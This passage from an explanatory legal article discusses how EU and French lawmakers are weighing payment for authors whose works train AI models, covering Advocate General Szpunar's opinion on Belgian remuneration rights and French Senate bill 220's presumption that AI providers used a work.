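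Advocate General Szpunar largely agreed on 19 November 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). Szpunar thinks a country may separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it, on several conditions. Right holders must remain able to allow the use for free. The law must prevent double payment, and platforms owe money only for content they had permission to show. The rights also must not hinder licences that cover several countries, and Szpunar considers the Belgian scheme contrary to EU law on this point. The Court has not yet ruled.

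If the Court of Justice follows Advocate General Szpunar, Strowel's proposal becomes easier to defend. But copying the Belgian design would not be enough, because under it authors are paid only when a company has obtained a licence, and a developer that trains under the Article 4 exception doesn't need one. To cover that training, lawmakers would have to attach payment to the exception, as they have done for private copying. They would also have to decide what "unwaivable" means for a blogger who is happy to let anyone train on her posts for free.

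### What lawmakers have done

The European Parliament called for fair payment and full transparency in a resolution of 10 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Le droit d'auteur et l'intelligence artificielle générative*, 2026). The resolution has political weight but creates no right to payment. In September the Commission opened a consultation that covers the use of protected works in AI, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). The Commission has not committed to any of the designs above.

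The French Senate's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026) describes bill 220, which goes further on proof: an AI provider could be presumed to have used a work. If a novelist showed, for example, that a chatbot reproduces passages from the novel or writes in the novelist's style, the provider would have to prove that it had not used the book. The Conseil d'État, which advises on French legislation, found no constitutional or European obstacle in March 2026, subject to some adjustments. A Senate committee then extended the rule to pending cases and replaced "exploited" with "used", because "exploited" touches on the reproduction right, which only the EU can regulate.

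The presumption would solve a problem of proof, since only the developer knows what it copied. But it would not make the copying unlawful. If Article 4 covers the training and the novelist never opted out, she could prove that the company used her book and still receive nothing. Style is also weak evidence, because a model can learn to imitate a famous novelist from reviews, quotations and other people's imitations.

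The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April (Satellifacts, *PPL IA et droit d'auteur*, 2026). Industry groups warned that some AI models could leave France but named none (Boero, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, 2026). A committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026), but the full Assembly ran out of time to examine the bill the next day (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026). If the presumption fails, the senators behind the bill want to tax AI providers' French revenue to compensate the cultural sector. This would resemble Senftleben's levy, except that the state would collect the money.
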